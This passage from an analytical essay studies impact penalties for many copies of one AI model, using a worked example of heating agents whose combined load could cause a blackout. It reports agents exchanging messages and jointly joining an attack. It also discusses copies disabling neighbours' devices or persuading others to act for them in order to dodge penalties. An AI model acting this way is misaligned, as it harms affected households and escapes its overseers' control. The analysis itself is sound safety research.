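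Different prompts can split the group more evenly. Each heating copy's prompt describes its own household, including whether anyone is home and how warm the rooms are. Suppose these details lead many copies to leave the heating off even on evenings when the price favors it. On half of all evenings, the price is unattractive and only about 5% of copies turn the heating on. On the other half, the share of copies that turn it on follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

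| Typical share on an attractive evening | Chance of a blackout | Charge pH |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | $332 |
| 60% | 50% | $5 |
| 65% | 50% | half a cent |

Variety among households preserves the penalty only if it brings the total close to the threshold. Between the first and last rows, the typical share rises by ten points and the chance of a blackout hardly changes, but the charge falls from hundreds of dollars to almost nothing.

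### Shared weights, shared signals and messages

Copies' choices can be correlated for several reasons. Shared weights make copies respond alike to the same input, but they don't guarantee the same action when inputs differ. If every copy followed a rule to switch the heater on only at even-numbered addresses, about half the heaters would stay off. The total would be almost the same each evening, and knowing one copy's address wouldn't help predict whether the grid fails.

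A shared signal can coordinate programs that have no weights in common. Any timer set to the cheapest minute would switch on at the same time as the heating copies, just as voters who have never met respond to the same recession. An operator who divided the households among five different models would therefore get less variety than expected if all five followed the same price. The models also share errors on test questions, since they have learned from much of the same text, and this is another reason to expect less variety.

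Copies can decide alike because they share weights or receive the same signal, even if they are never in contact. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, points out that separate instances of today's models have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only long enough to finish one small task. If this copy left its heater off, the others would never find out, so its choice could not change theirs.

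Messages between copies can change that, because one copy's act can then cause other copies to act, and its counterfactual impact includes theirs. In July 2026, according to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack, but they had been exchanging messages, so shared weights may not fully explain why so many joined. Suppose a copy's message would persuade 50,000 others to switch on their heaters, and every possible share of the remaining copies switching on is equally likely. The message then has about a 5% chance of causing the blackout, and an expected impact of about $10 million. A counterfactual penalty would count the message, even though it misses the heaters of copies that decide alike without communicating.

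Communication could also help the copies avoid a blackout. If 499,999 heaters can run safely, copies that exchange messages could take turns, with a different third of the households heating at the cheapest minute each evening. Their choices would be closely coordinated, but the number of heaters running would stay below the threshold every evening.

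## Should impact be measured for the copies' shared policy instead?

If a million heating copies always decide alike, none of them can prevent a blackout by acting alone, so a charge of pH on each copy is zero. They could prevent it only by following a different shared policy, the decision rule that all of them use. Designers might score that policy or give the copies a single shared budget. They could also charge each copy for what its choice indicates about the others, or make each copy ignore the others.

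### What one copy's choice indicates

Causal decision theory judges an option by what choosing it would cause, so it considers outcomes that depend on the option causally and not merely evidentially (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Evidential decision theory judges an option by what an observer should expect on learning that the agent chose it, whether or not the choice is the cause. Horwich's *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* argues that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle which theory is right.

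The charge pH is causal. An evidential charge would be

H × [P(blackout | this copy is on) − P(blackout | this copy is off)],

where the difference in brackets is the quantity that Mossel calls effect. Despite its name, it measures how strongly a copy's choice indicates a blackout, not what the copy causes. If the copies always choose alike, the charge is $200 million, so every copy holds back and the grid survives.

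But the charge can be badly wrong when something other than the copies' rule links their choices to the blackout. Suppose the same lines also serve 600,000 households whose heaters are on timers that switch them on only when the price is attractive. These heaters alone are enough to bring down the grid. A copy also switches on only when the price is attractive, so an observer who learned that it was on would expect a blackout. The formula would therefore charge the copy $200 million for a blackout that would have happened without it.

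The copy avoids this mistake if it calculates both probabilities after seeing the price, because it can already infer from the price what the timers will do. But further knowledge can reduce the evidential charge too much. A copy that sees 509,999 others already on expects a blackout whatever it does, so its evidential charge is zero, like its causal one.

Random choices cause a similar problem. If each copy independently switches on with a known probability q, one copy's act is no evidence about what the others do, and the evidential measure of its impact falls back to pH. The choice of q is still evidence about the other copies, because copies with the same weights should all choose the same q. An evidential measure for such copies therefore has to condition on the rule, meaning the choice of q, rather than on the act.

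Armstrong and Levinstein also use conditional probabilities, but they condition only on whether one AI's start signal got through its wire. They acknowledge in a footnote that designers interested in causal consequences might prefer another kind of comparison. The two comparisons agree for the heating copies because each copy has its own wire, and a blocked signal on one wire gives no evidence about the other 999,999 copies.

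If a single wire started all the copies, blocking the signal would keep all of them from running, so R would be $200 million on an evening when they all switch on. This alone would not change what they do, because a copy that took the others' choices as fixed would find that R was $200 million whether it switched on or held back, and would again choose based on the $1. The shared baseline helps only if each copy also evaluates its choice as one that all the copies make together.

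### Ignoring the other copies

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy, making each AI indifferent to the others, backfires for the heating copies. A copy that assumes the other heaters are off sees no danger and takes its dollar. All million copies do the same, so the grid fails every evening. Indifference makes the blackout the only possible result, whereas it was one of several equilibria under a charge of pH.

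The same indifference lets their two AIs, Alice and Bob, jointly aim a laser at an asteroid. With an ordinary baseline, in which Bob stays on, Alice would be penalized for the whole deflection because her coordinate is pivotal. Indifference removes that penalty, as its designers intend, but it would also remove the penalty for a harm, whether that harm needs two contributors or half a million.

Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and notice each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and would start inventing complicated explanations. Heating copies that can read the grid's load would have the same problem. A copy that assumes the others are off but sees the load of 499,999 heaters has to attribute that load to something else, and its charge then depends on the explanation it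 invents.

To get around this, Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting an AI learn general concepts of low impact in the world where the other AI is off, then apply them in the world where it is on. They worry about concepts such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which count as low-impact in the first world but are terrible in the second. They would like to exclude such concepts as artificial, but find no easy way to do so. Switching on at the cheapest minute is also harmless if the other copies are off and disastrous if they are on, but it is not artificial.

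Indifference may still help prevent deliberate cooperation, because an AI that cares only about worlds in which the others are off gains nothing by recruiting them. But the heating copies cause a blackout without recruiting anybody.

### The best rule for every copy

Writers on voting have also proposed judging a rule by what happens when everyone follows it. *Consequentialism and voting* discusses a 1980 example from John Harsanyi, in which a thousand voters all favour a very desirable measure that will pass only if every one of them votes for it. Harsanyi argued that act utilitarians would abstain but rule utilitarians would vote, because they choose the rule that would do the most good if they all followed it.

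Act utilitarians won't necessarily abstain, however. If each expects the other 999 to vote, every vote is pivotal and worth casting, but if each expects the others to stay at home, a single vote achieves nothing. Everyone voting and everyone staying at home are therefore both equilibria, and Harsanyi's claim about act utilitarians is true only of the second. Judging each act separately can produce the best result but doesn't guarantee it.

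For the heating copies, a shared-policy measure compares the world in which every copy follows a rule with the world in which none does. Take the rule "switch on with probability q", with each copy making its own random draw, and suppose the grid holds if no copy runs. The group's expected savings minus expected harm are

G(q) = n × g × q − H × P(blackout | q)

where n is the number of copies and g is the $1 that each saves.

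To find the best q, suppose one copy raises its own probability of switching on by a tiny amount d. Its expected saving rises by g × d. The extra chance of switching on matters only if the copy is pivotal, so the chance of a blackout rises by p × d. If all n copies raise their probability by d, the changes add up, and the slope of G is

n × (g − pH).

At the top of a hill the slope is zero, so pH = g. At that point, a single copy that counts pH against its own act is indifferent between switching on and holding back.

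| Probability q | Group's savings minus expected harm | One copy's gain from switching on (g − pH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 |
| 0.4976 | $497,500 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$99.6 million | −$160,000 |
| 0.5024 | −$199.5 million | $0 |
| 1 | −$199 million | $1 |

The best common probability is 0.4976, the stable mixture that copies can reach when each responds to its own charge. The slope of G is also zero at 0.5024, but that point is a local minimum. Beyond it, G rises slightly because the blackout is already practically certain and each extra heater saves another dollar.

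Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove a general version of this result. They note that people may deploy the same source code in many contexts at once, and that it can be useful to treat the instances as one agent. This agent has imperfect recall because no instance knows everything the others know. As the agent makes an action more probable, its total expected utility changes at a rate equal to the expected number of times it faces the decision multiplied by the causal value of taking the action once. For the heating copies, the expected number of times is n.

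A rule that uses more information can do slightly better than having every copy switch on with the same probability. If every copy had a serial number, the rule "switch on if your number is below 500,000" would run exactly 499,999 heaters and save about $2,500 more per evening. All the copies would still follow one rule, although they would not all act alike.

The condition pH = g assumes that each copy makes its own random draw. Suppose instead that the copies share one draw, so that all of them switch on with probability q and otherwise none do. Then p is zero, so the individual charge is also zero and doesn't deter any copy from switching on. A shared-policy measure still works, because G(q) is q × ($1 million − $200 million), which is highest when q is zero. Dividing the slope of G by n gives $1 − $200 for each copy, so the average harm per copy replaces pH.

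### Why individual charges can't choose between equilibria

If all members of a group have the same payoff, their best combination of choices must be an equilibrium, because any member who could do better by deviating would improve the result for everyone. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied this idea to voters who want the same outcome but have different information. He showed that whenever honest voting would let the group choose better on average than any one voter, some equilibrium does too. If the voters' situations are symmetric, they all use the same strategy in at least one such equilibrium.

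The heating copies fit this description once each copy counts every household's savings as well as the public's losses. Counting the other households' savings doesn't change any copy's choice, because one copy can't affect those savings.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to rules that are only better than their close neighbours. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule is better than its close neighbours, but one member could still gain by taking some other action. If every member becomes slightly more likely to take that action, and the shift is small enough, it will almost always change either nobody's action or exactly one member's. A change by one member is an improvement, so the group would gain from the shift, and the rule can't have been better than its close neighbours.

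If the probability of switching on rises by one in a billion for each of a million copies, the chance that exactly one copy changes its choice is about one in 1,000, and the chance that two or more do is about one in 2 million.

The theorem explains how individual charges can lead to the best common rule, but it applies to inferior rules too. In the heating example, q = 1 is better than any slightly smaller q, so the permanent blackout is a local optimum and an equilibrium.

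Emmons and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. Each group is large enough to need both taxis, so the team scores 1 if both taxis go to the same group and 0 if they split up. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the average score is 0.5 and neither taxi can improve it by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Yet tossing a fair coin is the worst rule the taxis could share. The heating mixture at 0.5024 is a similar equilibrium, since nearby common rules would all score higher.

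Measuring each copy's impact separately tests only whether one copy could do better by changing its own choice alone. Three shared probabilities pass this test: 0.4976, 0.5024 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that such causal equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, some of which may not be maxima. Their evidential test changes the rule for every instance that faces the same decision. Since all the heating copies face the same decision, only 0.4976 passes.

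*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) warns that the causal calculation is a straight-line approximation, which can give unreasonable values for large changes in the rule. In the blackout equilibrium, each copy would lose $1 by holding back. Extending that line to all million copies gives a predicted group loss of $1 million if nobody switched on. In fact, the group would gain $199 million, because the blackout would no longer happen.

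Designers can choose between the equilibria by comparing G at each of them, which a copy that calculates only its own charge doesn't do. Emmons and colleagues ran two search methods from ten random starting points each on randomly generated games for two to five players. In some games, a single run found the best known common rule as little as 24% of the time, but the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. In the heating example, a search that always moves uphill reaches 0.4976 from any start below 0.5024 and ends in the blackout from any start above 0.5024. Ten random starts would all end in the blackout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Otherwise, comparing G would identify the good rule.

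The calculation is easy for one threshold and identical copies. But Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best rule for agents with imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Designers of more complicated systems might have to accept a rule that is better than similar rules but may not be the best overall.

If the copies change separately, they may move away from even the best common rule. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain special cases, small joint changes that treat members differently can always improve a common rule with random choices. The best common rule was of this type in between 36% and 60% of their randomly generated games. In the heating example, if one copy became slightly more likely to switch on and another slightly less, the load would vary less and the chance of a blackout would fall. But the copies would then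 be following different rules, and designers could no longer judge them by scoring just one.

### Dividing a joint charge

Some researchers who study impact measures have proposed that several agents together should never have more impact than the sum of their individual budgets. Separate budgets fail this condition in the heating example, because the copies can together cause a blackout while each has a measured impact of zero. To meet the condition, a measure has to assign the copies individual impacts that add up to at least the harm they cause together.

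One way to measure the shared policy's impact is to charge every copy the full $200 million whenever the group causes a blackout, but this compares the whole group's harm with one copy's gain. Suppose the blackout cost the public only $300,000. If all million copies switched on, they would save $1 million and leave society $700,000 better off. But a copy that compared the $300,000 harm with its own $1 saving would stay off. Designers can avoid this by comparing totals, $300,000 with $1 million, or averages per copy, 30 cents with $1.

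Dividing the harm equally among the copies that switched on gives each copy its Shapley value, a standard measure of one member's share of a joint result. The Shapley value is the average difference a member makes by joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join. In a blackout with 510,000 heaters on, each copy is the 500,000th to join in one of every 510,000 orders, so its share is $392.

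Kagan argued that such a share doesn't measure the difference one copy made. Used as an incentive, though, it prevents the permanent blackout, because each copy's share of a blackout is at least $200 however many of the million copies switch on, which is more than the dollar it saves.

Equal shares create a different problem if the copies choose at random. A copy that contributes to a blackout is charged about $400, so it is indifferent between switching on and staying off when the chance of a blackout is about one in 400. The chance is that high when each copy switches on with probability 0.4986. The group then saves about $500,000 per evening and causes about $500,000 of expected harm, leaving no net benefit. Under pH the copies could settle at 0.4976 and keep nearly all the savings, because pH measures the increase in expected harm from one more heater, while an equal share measures only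 the average harm per heater.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, have tested a more elaborate division. They study robots that do no harm alone but cause problems together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty R for what the robots do. It then gives robot i a raw blame of

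b = ½ × [R* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

where R* is the largest possible penalty, ε is a tiny constant and Rᵢ is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Each robot's charge is its share of the total raw blame, multiplied by R.

They compared this method with difference rewards, which calculate the joint result with and without one agent's contribution, much as a counterfactual impact penalty does. In a test with two small robots, 40% of the states encountered were harmful when the robots ignored side effects, compared with 39% with difference rewards and 10% with the new method. The new method also did better in simulations of underwater, kitchen and warehouse robots.

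In those simulations, each additional robot increased the penalty, though by less and less. The formula works less well for a blackout, which has a sharp threshold. If all million heaters are on, no copy can reduce R, so all have the same raw blame and each is charged $200. If only 510,000 are on, the 490,000 copies that left their heaters off can't reduce R either, so they are also charged $200 each, and the copies that switched on pay no more than they do.

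Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ask only some of the robots to change their behaviour, usually half, because they think updating all of them is impractical in large systems. If half of a million heating copies held back, the other 500,000 would still switch on, which is enough to bring down the grid. The central monitor also needs a model of the joint harm. A monitor that could predict blackouts and communicate with every copy might do better to issue 499,999 permits to switch on each evening.

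### Reasons to interfere with others

A penalty for harm that other agents cause gives an AI a reason to stop them. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also prevents other people from causing them. Suppose 510,000 heaters are about to switch on, and a copy faces the full joint charge of $200 million if the grid fails. It could avoid the charge by disabling 10,001 of its neighbours' heaters. Some of those neighbours may have switched on their heating by hand because somebody in the house is ill.

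Excusing a copy for everything that other agents do creates the opposite incentive. The copy could avoid its penalty by persuading a neighbour, or another program, to flip the switch for it. Designers would need to distinguish manipulating other agents from merely acting in ways they respond to, which is hard to do without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Under a shared-policy measure, copies in the group have no need to disable one another, since they can follow a rule that keeps the load low. But the group may still have a reason to interfere with outsiders. If 300,000 ordinary timers use the same lines, only 199,999 copies can safely switch on, and each timer they disabled would let one more copy switch on and save a dollar. The measure would have to count the timer owners' losses too.

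### Which systems belong to the group?

Suppose two companies each run 500,000 heating copies on the same grid, and each scores the shared policy of its own copies. On an evening when all million heaters are on, neither company can prevent the blackout alone, because the other's 500,000 heaters are enough to cause it. Each company's impact is therefore scored as zero, which is the same problem that arose when the copies were scored individually.

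The result also depends on tiny differences in size. If one household changes supplier, the first company has 500,001 copies and the second has 499,999. The second company's impact on the same blackout is still zero, but the first company's is now $200 million, because the grid would hold if all its copies were off.

Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to several teams, where the members of each team follow a common rule. If no team can gain by slightly changing its own rule, then no individual member can gain by acting differently. This result guarantees stability, but in this example the stable outcome is the blackout.

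The same thing can happen within one company if the copies' prompts differ. Suppose a million copies are split evenly between prompts for occupied houses and prompts for empty ones. The evidential test that Tewolde and colleagues use changes the rule for one kind of situation at a time. If all the heaters are on, switching them off in only one kind of house wouldn't save the grid, so the rule that keeps them all on passes the test even though it causes a blackout. Designers have to score the rule for both kinds of house together.

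Shared weights are a natural way to define the group, since a model's developer can change all its copies at once. But an operator could then reduce the measured impact by dividing its customers among several slightly different models. Grouping all systems that respond to the same price would prevent this, though it would also include timers and competitors' products that the operator doesn't control. Each operator would then be penalized for other people's choices and, like a clingy copy, would have a reason to interfere with them.

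However designers draw the group's boundary, they must also specify a baseline, which is what would happen if none of the group's members were running. If 600,000 of the households would otherwise have used timers set to the same minute, the grid would fail in the baseline too, so even the shared policy of all million copies would have no measured impact on the blackout.
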